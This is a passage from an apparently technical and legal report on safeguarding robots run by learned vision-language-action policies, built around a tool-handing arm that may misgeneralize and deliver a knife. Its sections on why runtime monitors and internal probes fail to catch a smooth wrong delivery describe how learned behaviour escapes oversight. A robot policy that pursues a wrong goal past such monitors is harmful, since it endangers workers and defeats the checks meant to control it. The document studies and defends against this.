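*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, says that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give inaccurate results for a policy that gets into new situations. According to *PolaRiS* (2025), the physics simulator SIMPLER cannot test policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist, which rules out most of the leading vision-language-action models. Giving each policy a little extra training in REALM, another physics simulator, raised that simulator's average correlation to 0.88, but the policy tested then differs slightly from the one that will run in the workshop.

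Simulators have found dangerous behaviour that also occurs on real robots. In the Veo simulator, a Gemini Robotics policy was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both scenes with real robots and props, and the policy behaved in the same unsafe way. The study does not report how many simulated dangers failed to appear in reality, so it does not show how many false alarms to expect. An integrator could sensibly use a simulator to search thousands of arrangements, then repeat the worst ones on the real arm with blunt tools.

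### Proxies that nobody suspects

The main objection to all these tests is that someone has to suspect a proxy before testing for it. The table of arrangements includes a yellow-handled hex key only because its designer thought of colour. If the policy has learned to take the tool that casts the longest shadow, the arrangements may never reveal it.

The integrator can partly get round this by varying features systematically, without a theory about any of them. The recordings of the 400 demonstrations show which features stayed the same or always changed together, and the integrator can vary each of these. Ten features with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen trials can cover every combination of settings for any two features. If the arm fails in one of them, a few more trials should show which feature is responsible. These tests would catch many proxies that nobody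 had thought of, but only those that depend on a listed feature, and they could miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once.

Random variation requires even less foresight. If someone shuffles the tools before each trial, the driver lands in slot 1 a quarter of the time, so the chance that it is there in all five trials is about one in a thousand. But a program that randomises only the lighting and the colour of the bench never moves the tools. The Veo team searched for dangerous scenes more directly. They generated scenes and requests, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select those that contained a hazard, could be judged safely only from the image and the request together, and involved some ambiguity or a person nearby. These criteria could well produce a handover beside a knife, but they do not favour scenes that break a regularity in the training data.

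A third test is to examine the network's internal states, though this can be falsely reassuring. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the requested object from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, even though the policies nearly always went for the old object. An engineer who found "driver" in those states could therefore wrongly conclude that the arm would fetch the driver.

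What an engineer can detect depends on which part of the network they examine. *DeRail* (2026) found that differences between tasks remain clear throughout the part of π0.5 that processes language, but become much weaker in the part that generates movement. Chen and colleagues predicted the arm's actual choice more successfully when they compared the states that pass between the two parts, but they needed a list of known tasks to compare them with. Jiang and colleagues found that the internal states varied mainly with the requested object before fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general policy to a particular job, and mainly with the scene afterwards. An engineer could look for this change without suspecting any specific proxy, although the researchers did not establish that it causes the wrong choices.

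A simpler check compares the movements the policy proposes, without running them. *DeRail* did this by giving π0.5 the same image with four different instructions. In some situations the four proposed movements were almost identical, which suggests that the instruction had little influence there. The integrator of the example cell could instead keep the instruction fixed and vary the image, by photographing the rack with its tools in all 24 orders and giving the policy each photo with a request for the driver. The first second of proposed movement may not always show which slot the arm would go to. Where it does, the integrator can find the orders that would send the arm to the wrong tool, before anyone stands next to it.

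## Safety functions that do not rely on the learned policy

Tests can only expose a wrong goal that depends on something the tester varied. An engineer used to conventional machinery might reply that the search is unnecessary, because a properly safeguarded cell is safe whatever the policy is pursuing. The argument runs as follows:

1. A robot can injure someone only through some physical quantity, such as force, speed, distance or temperature.
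2. Conventional safety functions can keep each of these quantities within a harmless limit.
3. Those functions do not depend on the policy.
4. Therefore, nobody needs to know the policy's goal to make the cell safe.

The argument is much weaker because the rack in the example cell holds a knife. If the rack held only blunt tools, the argument would be nearly right, since a wrong delivery would waste a few seconds and a speed limit would take care of collisions.

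### The argument applied to the knife

Every injury involves a physical quantity. A cut comes from the pressure of an edge on skin. In the example cell, that pressure can come from the worker's own grip, which no limit on the arm can control.

The integrator has to keep an exposed blade out of reach of anyone who expects a handle, and a safety function can do this only if some part of it can distinguish a blade from a handle. A knife with a retracting blade would also solve the problem, but that is inherently safe design rather than a safety function, and somebody still has to realise that the knife could arrive without being requested.

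Safety functions can operate independently of the learned policy even when their specification depends on it. A light curtain, for example, works the same way whichever network runs the arm. But ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event", so someone has to name the event before anyone can design the function. In the example cell, the integrator named events by predicting what the policy would do, so the specification of the safety functions depended on those predictions.

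Setting every limit for the worst case, a trapped face, would remove much of this dependence. But the arm would move at about a twentieth of the speed allowed for a free hand, and the knife could still cut someone.

### Why the policy usually stays outside the safety system

ISO/IEC's report covers three uses of AI:

- AI can work inside a safety function, for example as a network that detects people and triggers a stop.
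- Conventional safety functions can protect people from equipment that AI controls. A light curtain around the example arm belongs here.
- AI can help engineers to design safety functions. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026), a language model drafts a condition under which the robot must reach a safe state before an approaching operator reaches it, with a margin of 1.5 times the braking distance.

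The report also sorts AI systems by usage level and by technology class. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes both scales. Usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where the AI is separated enough from the safety function to have no influence on it. Engineers can develop and review a class I system with existing techniques, a class II system only partly, and a class III system not at all. The hydrogen project chose level D. Its AI predicts how leaking gas will spread and informs the operators, while a separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic.

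In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two experts from Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health objected that the usage levels in a draft of this scheme do not account for the actual risk of the whole system. The objection applies to the example policy, which would get the same level if the rack held spoons.

The second of the three uses is the usual design for robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, concludes that industrial robots with vision-language-action models must work with certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops. The main reason for this design is the evidence that a safety function requires. At 60 handovers an hour, performance level d allows the example arm's safety functions about one dangerous failure in 135 million handovers. By the rule of three, the integrator would need about 400 million handovers without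 a dangerous failure, on racks arranged as they will be in use, to support a claim that the policy meets that rate.

Engineers can calculate the dangerous failure rate of conventional parts from component data, but they cannot use such data to calculate how often a learned policy will choose the wrong slot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design in which the parts that detect and evaluate the demand have a combined rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

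The older standards offer little help to anyone who still wants AI inside the safety function. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* gives safety integrity level (SIL) 2, from a parallel scale, as the counterpart of performance level d for the example arm's class. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because it makes software harder to understand, predict and verify. KAN's experts find no usable information on AI in that standard. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, developers build AI in ways that differ from what conventional safety standards recommend, and they must close this gap with other safety arguments.

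ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. The draft scope in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* still treats conventional safety functions around AI as a separate use. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

### Stops that work without the policy

Ding and colleagues divide a protective stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. A light curtain detects when someone breaks its beam. A fail-safe controller, which checks itself for faults, evaluates the signal and orders the stop. In the Siemens design, two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) then cut the power. None of these steps depends on the learned policy. The system stays stopped until a person has cleared the area and acknowledged the event.

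A monitored stop keeps the motors powered while a safety function checks that the arm does not move, so work can resume quickly. Zones and speed limits let the arm keep moving, but more slowly, at a distance from the worker. None of these measures prevents the worker from reaching for a stationary blade.

Some robots can't stop without their policy. A walking humanoid falls over when its power is cut, whereas a fixed arm comes to rest. Ding and colleagues built a certified chain of sensors and controllers around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. The last step still depended on the robot's balancing policy to bring it to a standstill and keep it upright, and they could not assign a performance level to that step. The argument that the safety functions are independent of the learned policy therefore fails for such a robot, even if it carries nothing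 sharp.

### Controllers that choose between safeguards

A robot cell with several safeguards also needs rules for when each applies and when work may resume. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) generates such rules for a cell at a British company, where an operator works with a robot arm and a spot welder.

The method starts from a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the cell, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each result. The engineer adds the hazards, the sensor that detects each one, and the possible responses. If a person comes close to the active welder, for example, the controller can switch off the welder, stop the arm and tell the person to leave. The model allows for faults and mistakes. In one example, the range finder misses 5% of approaches, and 20% of the approaches that the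 controller misses or handles too late lead to an accident. Each response has a score for how much it disrupts production and annoys the operator.

A program then searches for the controller that best meets the engineer's criteria, such as the highest production at an acceptable risk. Gleirscher and Calinescu tried this on seven increasingly detailed models. The controllers most often avoided every modelled accident when the search optimised the use of the safety measures, and avoided accidents less reliably when it rewarded production.

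These results cover only the accidents in the model, which for the welding cell are collisions, lighter contact and injuries from sparks. If an integrator added the state "the tool held is not the tool requested" to a model of the example cell, the method would require a sensor to detect it, and the integrator would discover that the cell doesn't have one.

### Filters that correct unsafe commands

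A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each command against a constraint, lets safe commands through, and replaces each unsafe command with the closest one that satisfies the constraint.

The filter could, for example, enforce a speed limit based on the separation distance. If the policy commands the example arm to approach the worker at 1 m/s from half a metre away, the filter reduces the approach speed to the permitted 0.5 m/s and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

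Another design replaces the whole controller. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) describes a heavy wheeled robot controlled by a neural network. A separate function compares the robot's motion with its intended motion. The permitted error starts at 0.04 and narrows towards 0.02. When a disturbance 82 seconds into a run pushed the error beyond this limit, the function switched permanently to a conventional controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability.

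Both designs suit constraints on movement. An arm that moves accurately toward slot 1 has almost no tracking error, and the distance filter would only slow its delivery of the knife. The constraint itself would have to include the tool to block the delivery.

A filter can also cause new problems for the policy, because a corrected command may take the arm somewhere none of the demonstrations went. This is another reason to test the policy and the filter together. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes more diverse demonstrations for robots that will run with safety filters.

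### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and failing execution

Filters check commands, whereas run-time monitors look for signs that the policy can't handle the current situation. Some monitors compare the current camera images, or the network's response to them, with those from training. For example, the supervisor Negri proposed for Amazon's warehouse robot would slow the robot down when its input looked unfamiliar. Other monitors look for signs that the robot's current attempt at the task is failing.

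*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that combines two checks. The first compares consecutive plans, which overlap because the policy plans several movements at a time, and treats large disagreements as a sign of erratic behaviour. This check would miss a robot that moves consistently but makes no progress on the task, so the second uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing.

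Many recent monitors instead read the policy's internal state, continually calculate a failure score, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, sets its threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks. This method, conformal prediction, can guarantee that no more than a chosen share of new successful runs will trigger a false alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires the calibration runs and new runs to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions. Its scores for successful runs stayed similar on unfamiliar tasks. This is encouraging evidence about false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the monitor will catch failures.

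Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore set two targets. The false-alarm rate must be at most α, and the share of failures that the monitor catches before they happen must be at least β. Calibration selects a threshold for which

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

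where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. Their monitor adds less than a millisecond per step and also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp. The team trained it on π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, using 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run for which calibration provided a guarantee, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier methods. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of such runs. That is much better than the 0% to 21% for earlier methods, but a safety engineer could not rely on it.

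Results on real arms can be even worse. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) improved an existing monitor by adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration. The monitor's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when it catches more failures and raises fewer false alarms. On a real arm running π0, the changes increased the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that raised the alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. With π0-FAST, the improved monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the constant alarm.

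### How a smooth wrong delivery gets past a monitor

After the swap in the example cell, the camera still shows the same rack, four tools and bench, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs may not flag anything. It could in principle flag the knife in slot 1, since none of the 400 demonstrations showed a knife there. But a monitor sensitive enough to do that would probably also flag a new glove or a coffee cup, and the integrator would be tempted to make it less sensitive.

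Erratic movement is no better as a warning sign. Nothing makes the slot-1 policy hesitate, so its successive plans agree with each other. In Chen and colleagues' probes of π0.5, the movement was unrecognisable only 4% of the time, so a check for erratic movement would have had little to detect.

A monitor that learns from examples of failure has a better chance if its training data includes the right examples. Podolinsky and colleagues mark the start of a failure at the point where the policy makes an obvious mistake or stops making progress. An annotator who knew that the worker had asked for the driver would mark a reach for the knife as a mistake, and the monitor might learn to recognise such reaches. But to collect those examples, the integrator would have to run the policy on rearranged racks, and would already have found the problem by doing so.

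The altered scenes that Rajaprakash and colleagues used in simulation would not supply such examples, because the researchers added distracting objects but deliberately kept the target, action and goal the same. These are nuisance changes, not counterfactual ones like the swap.

### Checking the tool itself

A more direct safeguard is to check whether the arm has the right tool. Suppose each tool in the example cell has an electronic tag, and a reader stands between the rack and the worker. The arm must hold the tool in front of the reader before entering the handover area. A simple program compares the tag with the request, and a safety function keeps the arm out of the area if they don't match or the reader finds no tag.

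This check detects the knife whether the policy selects for slot 1, yellow handles or long shadows. The integrator does not have to guess the proxy, which is a big advantage over the tests in the previous section. It would also detect a capability failure or perception error that led to the same wrong tool.

The tag check has to be independent of the policy in practice. If a learned speech recogniser turns "driver" into "knife" and passes the mistake to both the policy and the tag program, the tag program will accept the knife when the policy picks it. Selecting the tool with a row of four buttons would avoid this. The tag reader also has to be far enough from the rack that it does not pick up a neighbouring tag, and someone has to make sure that each tool carries the right tag. If the integrator relies on the check to prevent injuries, the whole chain from button to stop needs the same performance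 level as any other safety function for this arm.

The tag check confirms that the robot has the right tool, but not that the handle is facing the worker or that the worker has a free hand. A policy that always offers tools at a fixed point east of the bench would pass the check with the right driver and then hold it out at the seated worker's face. Preventing that requires another check, such as a sensor that confirms the height of the handover.

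The main drawback is that someone must specify the right outcome in a form that a simple device can test. For four named tools, a four-row table is enough. It is much harder if the worker says "bring me something to clean up this edge", and open-ended requests like this are a large part of the appeal of a vision-language-action model. Gao and colleagues note that when a robot washes a cup, successful movements do not establish that the cup is clean, because cleanliness needs its own observable criterion.

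Another learned model could assess the open-ended cases, as the vision-language model in Sentinel assesses progress. It might well recognise a knife, but it would put AI inside a safety function, and there would be the same lack of evidence for its failure rate. It could still be useful as an additional layer. Ding and colleagues use their humanoid's laser-based obstacle stop this way. It runs on the robot, but the certified safety argument does not rely on it.

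The integrator can often use a simpler check than one that defines the right tool for every request. For example, the check could allow only tools without an exposed blade into the handover area. Knives would go to a tray, where the worker can see the blade before reaching for it. The worker might still receive a hex key instead of a driver, which is annoying but harmless. The list of dangerous objects is usually much shorter than the list of correct answers, and it doesn't depend on how the worker words the request.

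### False stops and lost production

Any safeguard that can stop the arm will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) notes that overly cautious stops reduce efficiency. They can also reduce safety if workers get used to resetting the cell without looking or find a way to switch the monitor off.

Rare failures make this worse. Suppose the example arm makes 500 deliveries a day, one of which is wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of wrong deliveries with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor will raise about 25 false alarms a day and an average of less than one correct alarm, so about 3% of its alarms will be correct. At two minutes per reset, the cell loses about 50 minutes a day. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a bound on the probability that an alarm is correct, which is probably the most useful figure for a workshop deciding whether to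 install a monitor.

A tag reader that misses one tag in a thousand would cause a false stop about every two days, which is a strong practical reason to check the tool directly when the correct outcome is easy to specify.

The integrator can also make each stop less disruptive. The arm needs an immediate protective stop when a person is in its path, but not when a tag is missing or mismatched, because the arm is then still outside the handover area. In that case, the arm can put the tool in a reject tray and signal for help while the worker does other work.

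## Legal duties when the task, the layout or the model changes

A tag check works only if someone has specified which tools the arm may hand over. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require something similar for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must meet its safety requirements before they sell a machine or put it into service.

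A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The manufacturer of the example cell is therefore the integrator, or the employer if it assembled the cell itself. A firm that only supplied the trained policy probably has no duties under the Regulation unless it sells the policy separately as a safety component.

### Extra duties for machines that evolve

Every manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment with essentially the same five steps as ISO 12100. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy, the European Union adds several duties:

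- The risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale "as an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour.
- The control system must not make the machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- "It shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays inherently safe.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record "data on the safety related decision-making process", and the data must be kept for a year.
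- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators about its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why".

The duty to foresee evolution is of little help with the example cell, because its policy does not change after approval. The ordinary duties, which apply to all machines, are more useful. One is that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations". Putting a tool back in the wrong slot is surely such an error. Manufacturers must also allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, which should lead them to consider a seated worker. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* warns that foreseeing every interaction may be difficult with AI-enabled systems, but this one is easy to foresee.

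A manufacturer might be able to correct a programmed arm by changing the coordinates of a slot. A learned policy has no such setting to edit, so the manufacturer would have to retrain it, add a check or remove the knife. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) interprets the provision as requiring some way to interrupt or correct harmful actions. A stop button would let the worker interrupt the arm, but only if the worker had noticed the blade.

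After an accident, an investigator would want to know what the camera showed and which tool the policy chose. The recording duty covers only safety systems, so it might not apply to the policy. Any records it does require are kept "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when an authority asks for them, although Mahler notes that other laws might require their disclosure. Authorities can also ask for source code or programming logic, but reading the code that runs a neural network would not reveal whether the policy prefers slot 1.

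Announcing planned actions could even make matters worse. If the cell only repeats the worker's request, it will announce "torque driver" while the arm is carrying the knife.

### The defined task and movement space

Suppose the arm brings the knife along its usual route and stays within the permitted area. If "task and movement space" means a single region where the robot may work, the arm has complied. If the task and the space are separate limits, whether the arm has complied depends on how the manufacturer described the task.

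| Task description | Is bringing the knife to someone who asked for the driver outside the task? |
|---|---|
| Hand tools from the rack to the worker. | No |
| When the worker asks for the driver, bring the tool in slot 1. | No |
| Bring the tool that the worker asked for. | Yes |
| Bring only tools without an exposed blade to the handover area. | Yes, and so is bringing the knife on request |

A manufacturer could dispute the third answer by arguing that the cell is supposed to hand over knives when people ask for them, so bringing one is among its defined actions, and the arm merely did it at the wrong time. This argument has some merit, because if every mistake took the robot outside its task, the phrase would add little to the general rule that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". Still, a wrong delivery differs from a dropped driver because the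 arm carries out a request that nobody made. Treating the request as part of the task seems more natural, but no court can have applied the provision yet.

The fourth description avoids the argument. An inspector can test it without deciding what the worker meant, and a tag reader can enforce it.

The limit on movement space helps more with the policy that offers every tool at a fixed point east of the bench. The manufacturer can exclude the area around a seated worker's face, and a conventional safety function can keep the arm out of it. But someone still has to anticipate that a worker may be seated, because the same area may be a good place to hand a tool to someone standing.

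Mahler raises the more general problem that users often choose a robot's tasks and working area and change them frequently, while a software update or a new gripper may expand what the robot can do. Mahler leaves it to future standards to specify how the limits should adapt. This is particularly difficult for a vision-language-action model, because a task defined as "follow the worker's instructions" excludes almost nothing.

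### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. It could be read narrowly to cover only machines that keep learning after they enter service, or, at its broadest, to include any network that got its behaviour from training, even if its weights never change again.

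The ordinary meaning of "evolving" supports the narrow reading. The duty to foresee hazards that arise over the machine's lifecycle from its "intended evolution" also supports it, because that phrase would be an odd way to describe training that finished before the sale. Mahler also treats "evolving" as roughly equivalent to "self-learning" and gives the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles with experience.

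The purpose of the rules favours the broad reading. In the Regulation's recitals, the European Union justifies stricter treatment by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can have all four. The narrow reading would also exclude most systems a cautious engineer would consider using, since few such engineers would let a safety function keep learning while the robot works beside a person.

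Both sides can cite a recital that exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The frozen policy can no longer learn, so it seems to meet the first condition. But nobody programmed it to go to slot 1, so it arguably fails the second. The narrow reading fits the wording better, though it excludes systems that raise the concerns the legislators described.

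Official guidance has not settled the question. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed four other chapters of the guidance on 5 November, but the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI. The guidance will not be binding. IBF Solutions also reports a joint request that the EU postpone the AI provisions until at least 24 months after the official interpretation is complete.

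An integrator who cannot wait would be wise to assume that the frozen policy is covered. The extra work is modest for a cell with four tools, and a written task definition is useful even if the policy turns out not to be covered.

### When an outside assessor is needed

For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Machines on a special list need more than this. The stricter part of the list includes safety components and systems built into machines that have self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For these, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products.

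| Design of the example cell | Who assesses the learned part |
|---|---|
| The policy chooses tools, while a conventional speed limit and tag check protect the worker. | The manufacturer |
| A learned system detects people and stops the arm. | A notified body, if the system counts as self-evolving |
| The manufacturer relies on the policy to keep blades away from the worker. | A notified body, if the policy counts as self-evolving |

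The outside assessment covers only the learned safety system, not the whole machine. This limit is reasonable up to a point, because a conventional safety function can still protect the worker if a learned controller makes a mistake, but there may be nothing left to catch a mistake by a learned safety system.

The dispute over frozen networks matters less than it seems for people detectors, because protective devices that detect people are also on the less strict part of the list, whether or not they learn. Their manufacturers can assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements. A learned detector might well go beyond what those standards cover, and would then need a notified body anyway.

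Whether a policy needs outside assessment depends on what the manufacturer has already found, which is a weakness when the policy has learned a wrong goal. An integrator who never realises that the arm could bring the knife unasked will not assign a safety function to prevent it. The policy then stays off the special list, and no independent assessor examines the demonstrations.

Under the Regulation, the Commission can add a category of machines to the stricter part of the list if it presents a serious potential risk and there is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods". The difficulty of applying FMEA and STPA to learned goals would be relevant evidence, but the Commission would also need to show how serious the risk is.

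### The AI requirements due by August 2028

Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of Annex I to the EU's AI Act, so high-risk AI in machinery would have had to comply directly with both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly.

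The Commission must now write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until standards for these requirements exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on the relevant standards recognised under the AI Act. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer need a separate assessment under each law.

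Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move concerning, because workers can be seriously injured or killed when AI that protects them fails. Whether the move weakens their protection will depend on the delegated acts, because the legislators have required equivalent protection but left the Commission to decide how to provide it.

Even strict delegated acts might not cover the policy in the example cell, because they concern high-risk AI. Mahler explains that a robot's AI component counts as high-risk through machinery law only if it is a safety component that needs third-party assessment. A policy that only fetches tools is not such a component. The European Union adds in the recitals to the 2026 amendment that AI intended solely for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function, and that the provider determines the intended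 purpose.

This is unfortunate, because the AI Act's rules on training data are highly relevant to the slot-1 fault. They require data sets to take account of the setting where people will use the system. An assessor applying that rule to the example cell could reasonably ask why the 400 demonstrations show the rack in only one arrangement.

### New layouts, new workers and new weights

The European Union defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after the machine enters the market or service, that meets all the following conditions:

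- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a modification at work takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment and declaration. The table applies this definition to the example cell.

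| Change | Substantial modification? | Who has to deal with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps two tools, as the manufacturer foresaw. | No | The manufacturer, in the original assessment |
| Somebody swaps two tools, which the manufacturer overlooked. | Probably not | The employer, although the manufacturer's assessment was also deficient |
| A seated, left-handed worker takes over. | No, because the machine has not changed | The employer |
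| The manufacturer installs an update that it planned and assessed. | No | The manufacturer |
| The employer retrains the policy without the manufacturer's involvement. | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | The employer, who then becomes the manufacturer |

Swapping two tools looks more like ordinary use than a modification of the machine. Even if it is a modification, whether it is substantial may depend on the protective measure used. A tag reader connected to the safety controller is the kind of protective device that would make the swap substantial, because it would change the safety control system. If a sheath on the knife is enough, the swap does not require such a device, since a sheath would leave that system unchanged.

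Model updates are harder to judge. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. But a manufacturer can foresee monthly releases without knowing which slot the arm will go to after each one. New weights can also change the arm's path and its choice of tool, so mentioning updates in the technical file is poor evidence that they will be safe. A better plan would require every new version to pass the rearranged-rack tests before installation.

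The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) concludes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. In practice, they can hardly avoid doing so, because they can't tell whether a change creates a new hazard without checking. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported slow progress on its guidance about substantial modification, so difficult cases may remain uncertain for some time.

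An employer may have to carry out a new risk assessment even when a change is not a substantial modification. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to assess risks, adapt work to the individual and adjust their precautions as circumstances change. These duties apply when a new worker joins, even if the machine has not changed. But the employer can properly assess the risk to that worker only if the manufacturer has disclosed who took part in the training demonstrations and where they stood.

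### Duties in the United States

American law places more of the responsibility on the employer. The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's conformity declaration for industrial machinery, and OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specific to robots. OSHA relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and isolating them from energy sources during maintenance. It also relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

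ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218 with an added part for users, is voluntary, but OSHA can use industry standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised and that employers have a feasible way to reduce it. An employer who ignored the standard would therefore be in a weak legal position after an accident.

The word "recognised" matters for a learned policy. Everyone recognises that a knife can cut, but an employer might argue that the industry did not yet recognise the risk of a robot skilfully bringing the wrong tool. That argument would be much less convincing after a near miss, because the employer would then know about the problem, and it would also weaken as more studies like that of Chen and colleagues appear.

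Under American law, an employer's duty continues whether somebody moves the tools, assigns a different worker or updates the model. It does not depend on the EU's test of substantial modification. This avoids arguments about what counts as a modification, but it also means that no official has to approve the retrained policy before the robot arm runs again.

### Standards in preparation

European manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard can presume that their machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most existing machinery standards predate the new Regulation's AI provisions. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 standards for use under the Regulation, with restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements such as those on AI. A manufacturer could therefore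 comply with a recognised robot standard and still have to show by other means that the robot's learned safety function is acceptable.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, should eventually help, but all three parts were still in preparation in spring 2026. Because it is an international technical specification, following it would not automatically give European manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

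ISO is also preparing a standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, which was at the working-draft stage in 2025. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested relied on its learned balancing policy to stop safely. If frozen networks count as self-evolving, a European manufacturer of such a robot would need a notified body to assess that policy.

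## What the record of robot accidents shows

The European Commission would have to show how serious the risk is before it could move learned robot policies to the stricter part of its list, and accident records are an obvious place to look. None of the accidents described below is a confirmed case of goal misgeneralization. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because few accident reports contain enough detail to identify one.

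### What would count as a case

A field case would be an accident or near miss outside a research experiment that meets four conditions:

1. A learned policy was choosing the robot's movements. A recorded routine or a person with a remote control does not count.
2. The behaviour was skilled, meaning that the robot was clearly carrying out some recognisable task.
3. That task was not the intended one, although the two had matched throughout training.
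4. Logs or tests support this explanation over others, such as a perception error or a faulty sensor.

An investigator of a knife accident in the example cell could meet these conditions with a log of the worker's request for the driver, a camera image of the knife in slot 1, and repeat trials in which the arm goes to slot 1 regardless of what is there.

A robot can also kill someone while skilfully doing the intended task. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979. The inventory system had a fault, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The robot kept doing its normal job for half an hour before anyone found him.

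### Deaths and injuries in industry

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 robot-related deaths in a national census of fatal injuries at work. Of those killed, 35 were men and 32 worked in manufacturing, most often of vehicles and other transport equipment. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and most of the deaths happened when a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed someone.

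At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

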